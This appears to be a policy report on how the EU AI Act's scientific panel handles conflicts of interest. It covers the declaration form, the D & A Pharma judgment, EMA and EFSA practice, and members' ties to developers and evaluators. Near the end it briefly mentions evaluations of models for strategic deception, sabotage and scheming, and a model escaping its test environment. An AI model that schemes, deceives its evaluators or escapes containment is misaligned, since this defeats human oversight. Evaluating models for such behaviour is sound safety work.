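Suppose an expert fills in the form in September 2025. The expert tested models at a developer until 18 months earlier, from June 2021 to March 2024, and still holds EUR 60,000 of its ordinary shares, which carry far less than 5% of the votes. In April 2024 the expert joined a non-profit institute, which the developer has paid since January 2025 to test its models. The eligibility bar does not apply, because the expert no longer has a contract with the developer and the institute is not a provider.

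| Question | Answer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Yes | The developer, June 2021 to March 2024, model testing; the institute, April 2024 to present, research |
| 2. Decision-making | No | None |
| 3. Research support | Yes | The developer, January 2025 to present, payments to the institute for model tests |
| 4. Investments | Yes | Shares; the developer; ordinary shares from former employment |
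| 5. Intellectual property | No | None |
| 6. Statements and positions | No | None |
| 7. Close family | No | None |
| 8. Other information | Yes | The expert's own team carries out the tests, and the developer's payments cover part of its salaries |

Some of the "no" answers depend on details. The expert would have to answer "yes" to question 2 if they sat on the institute's management board, and to question 6 if they had spoken for the developer in a public consultation.

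Question 3 is the hardest to answer. "Yes" is the safer answer, because the question covers "any support" and the institute depends on the developer's payments, whatever their label in the contract. The expert could argue that the payments do not count, because the developer is buying a service and most of the form's examples of support are closer to grants or gifts. An expert who answered "no" would still have to describe the payments under question 8.

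The published PDF would show both jobs with their dates, the developer's payments to the institute, and that the expert owned shares in the developer. It would not show that the shares were worth EUR 60,000 unless the expert volunteered the figure. Without it, readers could not tell whether the holding was worth EUR 11,000 or EUR 5 million. The PDF also would not show how much of the institute's income came from the developer.

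These gaps matter when the panel deals with a named company, as it did when it supplied questions for the European Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the developer in this example received such a request, the declaration would show that the expert had a financial interest in the company, but not whether the expert had helped draft the questions.

If the expert sold the shares in 2027, the answer to question 4 on the updated form would be "no", and the form would not record the sale. The job at the developer would stay on the form longer, but the expert could leave it out of any form signed after March 2029.

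### Interests that the form can miss

The legal duty to declare in Article 10(3) covers "any interest" that may reasonably be perceived to compromise independence, with no minimum value or period. The limits in questions 1 to 7 of the Commission's form cannot narrow that duty, so an expert who truthfully answers "no" to all seven may still have something to declare under question 8.

Question 4 can miss small holdings that add up. An expert with EUR 9,000 in each of six developers can answer "no" despite having EUR 54,000 invested in the industry, almost as much as the former employee in the example. The expert would have a clear interest in advice that affected all six companies, such as advice on how strictly to evaluate models. The total belongs under question 8. Investment funds are harder to classify. A fund that buys only AI companies raises the same concern as direct shareholdings,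 while a broad index fund is unlikely to influence anyone's advice.

Future employment is another gap, because question 1 covers only the past five years. A member who has accepted a job at a developer must report it as an upcoming activity. A member who is still negotiating should disclose the talks under question 8, because a reasonable observer would doubt that person's independence from the company. A member who only hopes for an offer has nothing definite to declare, although that hope could influence the member's advice more than a job that ended four years ago.

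The form's definition of close family leaves out siblings, in-laws and unregistered partners, so an expert whose sister runs an AI developer can answer "no" to question 7. However, the regulation requires experts to declare relevant interests "including" those of close family members, which does not rule out other relatives. The expert should therefore mention the sister's position under question 8. The privacy statement covers only the relatives in the form's definition, so the expert might reasonably describe the sister's role without naming her.

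Funding through intermediaries is the hardest to trace. If a developer gives money to a foundation and the foundation supports an institute, an expert at the institute must name the foundation under question 3 but not the foundation's donors. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, accuses AI providers of setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence enforcers indirectly. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that a UN panel on AI has faced a similar complaint over its ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

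Question 8 covers a donor behind a foundation if the expert knows about the donor and thinks the connection could be seen as undermining their independence. Many researchers do not know where a foundation's money comes from, and the form does not require them to find out.

Question 8 is difficult to enforce even when experts know all the facts. To show that an expert wrongly omitted an interest, the Commission would have to argue about how that interest would look to others, whereas a brokerage statement can prove that an answer to question 4 was false. The Commission could avoid much of that argument by adding specific questions about total holdings in AI companies, current job negotiations and the known donors behind research grants.

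## Excluding conflicts of interest or managing them

When a declaration reveals a conflict of interest, the Commission can either keep the expert off the panel or appoint them and keep them out of the work the conflict affects. In October 2024 it proposed a rule close to full exclusion. The regulation it adopted in March 2025 excludes only people who work for a provider or have a contract with one, and leaves other conflicts to be managed case by case.

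### The change between the draft and the final text

The European Commission published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) on 18 October 2024 and accepted public comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quoted the two main provisions on conflicts of interest. Draft Article 10(2) prohibited experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Draft Article 3(3)(a) required the Commission to select experts with a view to their "independence, impartiality, objectivity and absence of conflict of interest".

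The final text keeps independence, impartiality and objectivity as selection criteria, but the absence of conflicts of interest is no longer one. It also replaces the ban on financial or other interests with a ban on employment and contracts. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the sensitive matters on which the Commission had made significant changes.

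Experts who own shares in providers gained most from the change. The draft would have excluded an expert with even a small holding in a provider, whereas now such a holding is at most an interest to be declared and managed. But the draft rule would have been hard to apply literally, because a bank or a retailer can be a provider, and people with ordinary savings in its shares would have been excluded.

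The new wording also helps people with interests outside the AI industry. LexisNexis noted that work for right holders or think tanks does not expressly count against an expert. A lawyer who advises publishers in copyright suits against AI developers has a stake in how strictly the AI Office treats those developers. The draft's "absence of conflict of interest" would have covered that stake, but the final ban does not, because a publisher is not usually an AI provider.

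The regulation's recitals give no reason for the change, and neither do the known consultation responses. ICCL wanted a stricter draft and asked for a sentence in Article 10(3) making any expert with a declared conflict ineligible. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked the Commission in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) to publish declarations within two weeks, but did not propose changing the ban itself. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society for computing, did not discuss conflicts in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), but warned that a limit of three experts per member state could make it harder to find scarce specialists.

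One possible explanation is an inconsistency that ICCL had pointed out in the draft. Under recital 6, the chair and the secretariat were to take "possible conflicts of interests" into account when choosing people for a task. ICCL objected that there would be no conflicts to consider if the Commission had selected only experts without them, and asked it to amend the recital. The Commission instead resolved the inconsistency by keeping the recital and dropping the requirement that experts have no conflicts.

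The member states had to approve the regulation, and they may also have contributed to the decision not to adopt a strict conflict rule. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) reports that they used their power of approval to press for national quotas. Quotas shrink the pool of candidates for each seat, and a strict conflict rule would have shrunk it further. There is no public evidence that this was the reason for the decision.

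### The case for exclusion

ICCL had argued for exclusion in a letter to the Commission on 24 September 2024, before the draft appeared. It claimed that AI companies fund academics and think tanks to influence enforcers, that nobody can manage the resulting conflicts, that courts can annul decisions that conflicted experts helped to make, and that there are enough experts without conflicts.

The letter supports the claim about funding with a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares Big Tech's support for academia with Big Tobacco's, and a 2017 Wall Street Journal investigation of Google's payments to professors. Such evidence can show that companies try to buy influence, but not how far a particular grant changes a particular researcher's conclusions. Excluding grant holders also would not remove all of the influence. If companies shape a whole field by deciding which questions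 get money, researchers who never took any still work with the benchmarks and assumptions that the money produced.

ICCL quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, as writing that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." But Article 68(4) of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". The legislature evidently thought that conflicts could be managed, although "prevent" also leaves room for exclusion.

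Whether Michaels is right about the scientific panel depends on the kind of tie. A member whose spouse works for a maker of medical imaging software can remove the conflict by staying out of the rare task that concerns that company. But a member whose research depends on money from OpenAI would have to stay out of work on OpenAI's models, on its competitors' models, and probably on the evaluation methods that the AI Office will apply to all of them. ICCL's conclusion is therefore nearly right for ties to the largest developers, because a recusal that broad would leave the member with little of the panel's main work.

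ICCL's letter is weakest on the supply of experts. ICCL claims that the Commission will have no difficulty finding excellent and impartial experts, since the Commission and the member states fund the best academics in their fields. But researchers who receive public money can also take company money. The letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US competition official, who said that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in a range of fields. If Kanter was right, 60 seats would be hard to fill with neutral experts. ICCL did allow for a shortage, suggesting in a footnote that conflicted experts could join the Advisory Forum, where members openly represent interests.

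That leaves the claim about annulment, for which ICCL relied on a judgment about a medicine for alcohol dependence.

### The *D & A Pharma* judgment

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU, and the Commission then authorises or refuses them. In June 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied for authorisation of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee for human medicines gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted a specially convened group of experts. The committee's second opinion, in April 2020, was also unfavourable, and the Commission refused authorisation that July.

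D & A Pharma objected to two members of the expert group. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was the principal investigator in a late-stage European trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the company's case in 2022. It reasoned that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led the group and that the company had produced no evidence of bias. It also found that the two medicines were not rival products, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

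On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of this reasoning in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). It started from the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to have one's affairs handled impartially. Impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns actual prejudice, and an objective side, which requires an EU body to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". A company that relies on objective impartiality does not have to prove that an expert said or did anything wrong, which it usually could not do anyway because the experts' discussions are confidential.

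The Court held that a conflict affecting one member of the expert group seriously taints the procedure. Any member may have considerable influence on the discussion, whether or not they lead the group, and a collective opinion does not remove that influence or the doubts it creates.

It was also wrong to treat the two medicines as belonging to separate markets without looking at how doctors would use them, because a doctor might switch the same patient from one to the other. If the medicines did compete, the company behind AD 04 had a considerable commercial interest in Hopveus being refused.

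EMA defended its rules as a balance between impartiality and expertise. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that EMA has broad discretion to strike that balance, and that restrictions can vary with the importance of the interest. But it held that an agency may not settle for inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". EMA could not let the investigator of a rival product join the group's discussions, even if the investigator left before the final deliberations and the vote.

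The Court did annul the Commission's refusal on Hopveus, but for another reason. EMA had promised in published guidelines to consult a standing advisory group whenever an applicant asked for one in good time and gave reasons, but its committee had convened a special group instead of the standing group on psychiatry. The Court did not decide whether the conflicts alone would have justified annulment, though it noted that a lack of objective impartiality in EMA's committee can make the Commission's final decision unlawful. ICCL's prediction that providers will successfully challenge the work of a panel that isn't impartial is therefore reasonable, but this case doesn't prove it.

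Within days of the judgment, EMA annulled its neurology group's advice of 11 March 2024 on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, delaying the drug's approval, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

### How far the judgment applies to the scientific panel

Article 41 of the Charter binds every EU institution and body, so the AI Office must also act with objective impartiality. The comparison is closest when the panel deals with a named company. The panel can issue a qualified alert about one provider's model, advise on classifying that model and advise on the measures that follow an alert, and each of these can contribute to a decision against the provider. A panel member working for a direct competitor would be in much the same position as Expert B.

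The Court's approach to rivals is also relevant here. Two developers may sell to the same customers even if one describes its model as a coding tool and the other as a general assistant. The Commission would be unwise to rely on these descriptions when deciding whether a member's tie is to a competitor.

The Commission could argue, though not very strongly, that the panel only advises and the AI Office makes its own decisions. EMA's expert group was also advisory, and two further bodies considered the application after it. The Commission has a better argument when the panel does general work, such as advising on a benchmark or a template for all providers. The panel is then not handling any one company's affairs, so the right to have one's own affairs handled impartially is harder to invoke. Someone who helped design a benchmark that favoured a particular developer might therefore do lasting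 damage without giving anyone a good case in court.

The panel's size might also matter. One member among 60 has less influence than one in a small expert group, and the Court said only that each member may have considerable influence "in some circumstances". But it based its ruling partly on the conflicted member's chance to contribute to the discussion, and a well-informed member can sway a large meeting.

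The threat of annulment also protects only against bias that hurts the provider. A provider that the Commission has burdened with new duties has a strong reason to sue and to look for panel members with ties to its competitors. If members with ties to the provider persuade the AI Office not to act, the provider has no reason to sue, and anyone else would have trouble showing that the decision affected them enough to give them standing. ICCL's letter is mainly about industry influence over enforcers. That influence would more often lead to inaction, so the judgment gives less protection against it.

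The judgment requires the Commission to keep experts with a conflict of interest out of the procedures in which that conflict creates a legitimate doubt, including the discussions. A strict system of recusal would satisfy this requirement, so the Commission does not have to exclude everyone with a conflict from the panel.

### Impartiality as a group

Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the negotiations on the Act, argued in October 2025 for tolerating some ties to industry. Zenner wanted the panel to include people outside the leading companies who had uncovered the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI models. Research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work often connect such people to industry. In Zenner's view, this need not be a problem as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel "is impartial as a group".

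The eligibility rules already bar panel members from holding a red-teaming contract with a provider during their term of office, so Zenner's argument matters more for research grants, past contracts and work at an institute that a developer pays.

The argument has some force when the whole panel votes. If six of the 60 members had ties to the same developer, they could not block an alert by themselves, because the other 54 could still supply the 31 votes it needs. Those 54 could also challenge weak reasoning, whatever the motives behind it.

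The argument is much weaker when a rapporteur and two contributors do a task. If the Commission chose three members at random from the same panel, the chance of picking at least one of the six would be about 28%. In practice, the Commission checks for conflicts, which lowers the chance. But it also looks for expertise, which may raise it, because the people who know a developer's models best are more likely to have worked with the developer.

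The rest of the panel would also struggle to correct a biased draft. Only these three see the provider's documents, so the other 57 members may never learn of an unfavourable test result that the draft leaves out. Ordinary advice also doesn't need their approval.

Mixing the three members who handle a file would not solve the problem. The Court of Justice refused to treat members in a leading role as the only ones whose conflicts matter, so a contributor's ties would still matter even if the Commission appointed a rapporteur without any. Pairing members with ties to competing developers would be worse, since they might agree on advice that suited both companies and hurt a third. A panel that is balanced overall can still assign a company's file to members with conflicts of interest. Zenner's condition is therefore useful for deciding whom to appoint, but it cannot replace a conflict check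 for each task.

### The tools for managing a conflict

The Commission has different tools at the appointment stage, before a task, during it and in serious cases of non-compliance.

**At appointment.** Under the guidance attached to the European Commission's call, officials who reject an applicant because of a conflict must tell them the outcome of the assessment. If officials instead appoint the applicant with restrictions, they may exclude the expert from certain meetings or from activities such as drafting opinions. They may also require the expert to abstain from discussing certain agenda items, voting on them, or both.

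The "and/or" is risky because it would allow a member with a conflict to join the discussion and abstain only from the vote, which is close to what the Court of Justice rejected in *D & A Pharma*. When the item concerns a named provider and the member has a current tie to it or to a competitor, the Commission should exclude the member from both the discussion and the vote.

Article 7(1) of the implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider "possible conflicts of interest" when it appoints members to a task, along with expertise, availability and security concerns. Because these are all factors to weigh, the Commission could appoint a specialist with a conflict on the grounds that nobody else knows the subject as well. *D & A Pharma* would make that choice hard to defend in a case about one company.

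The check also has gaps. The check in Article 7(1) applies only to appointments, but Article 7(2) allows members to start preparing a qualified alert on their own initiative, without being appointed. Three members with ties to one developer could start work on an alert about its competitor, and it would be up to the secretariat to stop them under its general duty to manage conflicts. Article 19(4), on appointing the three members who advise on measures after an alert, also does not mention conflicts or refer to Article 7, although the Commission would probably apply the same check.

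Under Article 7(3), an expert who can no longer perform a task effectively must notify the Commission, which then appoints someone else. The article does not name conflicts of interest as a reason, but an expert whose institute received a developer's grant halfway through a task could use this rule to withdraw.

Under Article 7(4), a member can be removed from a panel task after the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model. Without this rule, someone who had tested a model for the Commission might lead the panel's review of the same test results. This conflict comes from the member's own findings and from working for the Commission, and it could arise without any tie to industry. The rule does not cover votes of the full panel.

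Recusal makes it harder for the panel to issue an alert, and the Commission cannot easily avoid this. If the six members in the example above recuse themselves, an alert still needs 31 votes, but only 54 members can vote, so the share who must agree rises from just over half to 57%. The difficulty grows with the number of conflicts the Commission accepts at appointment and handles later through recusal, and it is greatest for alerts about the companies to which members have the most ties.

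The Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions in Article 10, but a conflict of interest does not by itself breach those conditions. A member who declares a large new research grant from a provider has done what the regulation requires. To dismiss that member, the Commission would have to show that the grant had ended the member's general independence from the provider. It would have a simpler case against a member who hid the grant.

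The call for applications also allows the Commission to dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations. This could apply to a member whose conflicts of interest keep them out of discussions on half the agenda. However, the regulation does not include this ground for dismissal, so a member dismissed on it could argue that the Commission had no power to add it. A dismissed member's replacement normally comes from the reserve list.

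### The missing rules of procedure

Many of the remaining questions belong in the panel's rules of procedure. Under Article 8 of the implementing regulation, these rules must regulate voting and ensure that members apply the principles on independence, commitment, transparency and confidentiality. The panel adopts the rules by a simple majority of its members, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement.

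The panel's rules of procedure must be public, but the European Commission's page for the panel does not link to any. The page was last updated on 5 November 2026, five months after the panel took office. It links to the members' biographies, declarations of interests, and signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment.

Without the rules, a provider or a journalist cannot tell whether members must announce their conflicts at the start of each meeting, who decides when a member disputes a recusal, or whether the minutes record who left the room. They also cannot tell whether members with a conflict may still receive the papers for an item they cannot discuss.

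If the panel published a recusal rule and then ignored it, a provider could rely on the rule, by the logic of *D & A Pharma*. In that case, the Court of Justice held EMA to its own published guidelines, because an EU body that announces how it will use its discretion generally cannot depart from what it announced. This would give the secretariat a reason to propose modest rules, but it would also make the rules more useful to everyone outside the panel.

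### The rules at the EU's medicines and food agencies

EMA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have managed conflicts of interest among scientific experts for more than 20 years. Both combine bans with restrictions on particular tasks, and set out in advance what follows from each type of interest.

By law, EMA's experts may not have interests in the pharmaceutical industry "which could affect their impartiality". The detailed rules are in the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2025. After *D & A Pharma* and an earlier judgment, the agency extended its restrictions beyond the product in which an expert has an interest to other products for the same condition. Restricted experts must now stay out of the discussion as well as the deliberation and vote (EMA, 2025).

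EFSA's board approved its current policy in June 2024. EFSA (2024) defines a conflict of interest in almost the same words as the scientific panel's form, but sets stricter consequences for one. The policy bars people who work for the food industry or for non-governmental organisations, whereas the AI panel includes members from civil society. The detailed implementing rules date from March 2025 (EFSA, 2025).

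| Interest | Scientific panel | EMA | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current industry job | Ban covers jobs with AI providers | Banned | Banned |
| Current shares | Declared above EUR 10,000 or 5% of votes, no automatic ban | Banned at any value, except through diversified and independently managed funds | Banned if EFSA's work affects the business |
| Past industry job | Declared for five years, no fixed restriction | No work on that company's products for three years | Two-year cooling-off for many professional interests that overlap with the expert's work |
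| Company money for research | Declared, no cap | Expert cannot be rapporteur on the company's products | At most 25% of the expert's research budget in EFSA's field |

The former employee in the example on declarations, who left a developer 18 months before applying and kept EUR 60,000 of its shares, could not work for EMA in the equivalent position while still holding the shares. After giving them up, the expert still could not work on the former employer's products for another year and a half. For the scientific panel, the Commission would use its judgment to decide each of these questions.

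Some of EMA's rules would fill gaps in the panel's system. A member who intends to take a job with a company must tell EMA immediately, whether or not there is a contract, and the agency then stops the member's work. The panel's form has no question about job negotiations. EMA also publishes the minutes of its scientific committees, including any restrictions on individual members, so outsiders can see that a recusal took place.

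EMA's rule on universities is the most useful. If a unit of a research organisation makes medicines, EMA treats that unit like a company, but not the rest of the organisation. EMA developed this approach after a 2023 judgment. Agence Europe's *Court finds a university hospital cannot be considered a ‘pharmaceutical undertaking’* reports the court's finding that such a hospital is not a pharmaceutical company and that its experts can take part in EMA's work. A similar rule for AI would exclude the staff of a university laboratory that markets a model, but allow a law professor at the same university to serve. The implementing regulation refers only to "a provider" and does not distinguish between a unit and the rest of its organisation.

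EMA may also invite someone with a disqualifying interest as an "expert witness", who gives evidence and answers questions but takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions. The scientific panel could do something similar through its public hearings with stakeholders. This option weakens the argument that excluding experts with conflicts of interest would deprive the panel of the best knowledge, although a witness cannot study confidential documents or correct a draft.

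Stricter rules can also exclude useful experts. When EMA consulted on its revision, BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents European medical societies, warned that the changes could unduly reduce the number of highly qualified experts and so the quality of the advice. EFA, a federation of patients' groups, fears that EMA will exclude patients merely because they have advised companies on what patients need. LexisNexis expected the greatest difficulty in rare diseases, where specialists are few and most work with industry. Testing the most advanced AI models is a similarly small field.

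Even detailed rules depend on honest declarations. The campaign group Testbiotech alleges in *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* that some members of an EFSA panel supported lobby organisations without declaring it. EFSA requires experts to renew their declarations at least once a year and checks a sample for accuracy. It can ban people who break the rules from working with it again. The implementing regulation for the scientific panel provides for dismissal, but not for annual renewal or sample checks.

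## Recruiting the panel and the ties of its members

The European Commission published its call for experts on 16 June 2025 and accepted applications until 14 September. It appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after Article 68 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the press release on the appointments, gives no reason for the wait. Officials had to read the applications, assess each declaration of interests and then choose among the successful candidates to meet rules on nationality and gender, which probably explains part of the delay. The delay did not affect qualified alerts, because the panel's power to issue them began only in August 2026. But providers of general-purpose AI models had legal duties from August 2025, and for most of the following year the AI Office had to work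 without the panel on testing and classifying their models.

### Who could apply

Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact. In its call, the European Commission also asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas. Universities have long studied some of the topics, such as discrimination. Others involve work often done by AI developers or their contractors, such as preventing the theft of model weights, red-teaming, and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Experts in those topics are more likely to have worked with a developer.

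Applicants could include a statement from a public authority in an EU or EEA state attesting to their expertise. Governments could therefore back a candidate, although the call gives such statements no particular weight. Zenner urged the Commission not to "blindly trust" member states' recommendations.

Panel membership pays little. The Commission pays members only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, and otherwise covers travel and sometimes subsistence. Most members therefore need another income, which cannot come from a job with an AI provider. Specialists who earned part of their living by consulting for developers had to give up that income to apply.

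### The nationality rules

Article 3(4) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires one to three nationals from each EU member state and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 states must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members. Switzerland is outside this group, although Zenner includes it, because it is not in the EEA. Swiss candidates therefore compete with Americans and Britons for the other 12 seats.

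The Commission may leave a state out if no applicant from there meets the criteria in the call, or if including one would prevent the panel from covering the relevant areas of expertise well enough. As worded, these exceptions could also apply to the maximum of three, but recital 4 suggests they do not, since it sets the maximum "in any event".

Independence is one of the criteria in the call, so the Commission can fill a national seat only with an independent expert. The effect depends on the size of the country. Suppose ten specialists from a large state apply and four have contracts with providers. Six candidates remain for at most three seats, so the criterion has little effect on the panel. If a small state has two applicants and one has such a contract, the Commission must appoint the other or rely on an exception.

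The members' nationalities, which the European Commission publishes with their names, show how the rules worked out:

| Nationals on the panel | EU and EEA states |
|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia |
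| None | Liechtenstein |

The panel has 49 members from EU and EEA states, one more than the minimum. Of the other 11, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Seven states reached the maximum of three members, so the Commission may well have turned down qualified people from those countries because of their nationality.

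The quotas are based on nationality, regardless of where people work. A Swede at an American research organisation fills a Swedish seat, while an Egyptian at a German institute takes one of the 12 seats for the rest of the world. This softens the quotas, because the Commission can recruit Europeans who have gone abroad to work on the most advanced models. It also means that a panel with 49 EU and EEA nationals may include some who work outside Europe.

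The quotas could also influence how the Commission handles conflicts of interest later. When it replaces a dismissed member, it must aim to preserve geographic representation, and it normally has to choose from the reserve list. If the only member from a small state developed a serious conflict of interest and the reserve list had nobody else from that state, dismissing that member would leave the state without one, at least until a new call. The Commission would have a reason to restrict the member's work instead of dismissing them.

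### Whether experts without industry ties are scarce

Before the appointments, ICCL and the ACM's European policy committee disagreed about how easy it would be to find suitable experts. In October 2025, seven months before the Commission announced its choices, Zenner reported that the call had attracted hundreds of applicants, but he had doubts about finding the right ones. He questioned whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each had someone ready for the job. He also thought that the best researchers often had industry contacts, though he gave no figures.

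The Commission then filled all 60 seats, with at least one national of every member state. But the eligibility rules allow experts to have worked for developers, own shares in them and do research they fund, so the Commission could have filled the panel even if experts with no industry ties were rare.

Better evidence would be the number of applicants who failed the independence test, and the number of people who declined a seat or never applied because they would have had to end a contract. Neither the press release nor the Commission's page for the panel gives these figures, although the Commission did publish the number of applications for the Advisory Forum. The claim that qualified experts without industry ties are hard to find is therefore still based on predictions.

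Research on company funding gives a rough idea of how common such ties are. ICCL's argument that AI providers have captured academia relies partly on the Abdallas' 2021 paper. They studied tenure-track AI researchers at four North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. The paper predates the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT, and its sample is weak evidence about Europe. It also covers a much broader set of ties than the eligibility bar does, since a company's grant to a university often does not trigger the bar.

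### Where the members work

Most of the panel's members are academics. Three of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. Two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the centre, according to the University of Cambridge. One panel member in twelve therefore has a past or present connection to it. The independence rules concern ties to AI providers and do not limit how many members may come from one institution.

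Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin for the panel. They are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationals, so they fill three of the 12 seats open to people from outside the EU and EEA.

The eligibility bar may treat British and continental academics differently. A university that runs its own AI assistant can be a provider only if it puts the assistant into service in the Union. An enrolment assistant that Cambridge built for students in Britain would not ordinarily meet that condition, while the same assistant at a German university would. On the strictest reading, only the German university's professors would be ineligible, although the assistant is no more likely to bias them than the Cambridge professors.

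The Commission's page for the panel links to the declarations but gives no totals for how many members declared past jobs at AI developers, shares in them or research money from them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the page alone whether the panel meets Zenner's condition that a "decent number" of members should have no industry ties.

Even an ordinary university post can require a "yes" on the forms, so a useful count would separate ties to AI providers from ties to universities, charities and public bodies, and current ties from past ones. It would also show how many members have ties to the same company, because ten members with ties to OpenAI pose more of a problem for the panel than ten with ties to ten small firms.

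### Former employees of developers

Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton previously worked at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls previously worked at Google DeepMind. Past employment does not breach the eligibility bar or imply misconduct. In its press release, the Commission presented experience in "industry" as one of the panel's strengths, alongside experience in frontier AI and technical auditing.

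The Commission has good reason to value experience at an AI developer. Someone who has worked at one knows what records the company is likely to keep, who can delay a release and which tests staff tend to skip under time pressure. That knowledge would help anyone drafting questions about how a model escaped its test environment.

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) rules would restrict former employees more than the panel's case-by-case approach does. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. If the AI panel had a rule like EMA's, which bars experts from work on a former employer's products for three years, he could not work on OpenAI's models until October 2027, about 16 months into his 24-month term. It would have kept him out of the panel's work on the AI Office's questions to OpenAI in autumn 2026.

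Officials cannot easily predict how a past job will affect an expert's judgement. Former employees may trust old colleagues too readily, or may have left because they disagreed with the company. A fixed waiting period means officials do not have to guess, but it also excludes people whose inside knowledge is still fresh.

### Staff of organisations that test models

Members who work for external evaluators are a harder case because their employers have current ties to developers. Hjalmar Wijk is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own and what risks they pose. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Wijk as one of two leaders of a research project that METR carried out in close collaboration with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

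Several other members are known for similar work. Michael Chen has worked on policy at METR. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, where Stix has led work on AI governance, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the safety of AI models. The Commission's list gives no employers, so readers would have to check the declarations to see which posts these members held when they joined the panel.

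These are close to the people Zenner wanted on the panel, but outsiders can rarely study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR and others examined GPT-5. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's page of evaluations, lists findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published on 9 July 2026, five weeks after the panel took office. Apollo had tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

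METR says it is funded by donations. AI companies have also given it access to models and free usage credits, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, making it less dependent on any single developer for money. It still depends on developers for access to their unreleased models, because only they can grant it.

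### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 these relationships became much closer. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

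METR publishes the results. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions. The company believes evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund METR, so Anthropic is apparently not paying for the team's work, but it does provide valuable workspace and equipment, as well as access that METR would not otherwise have.

Three weeks later, an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed how the redactions can work. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could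 disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is more openness than a normal confidentiality agreement allows. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the central points, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

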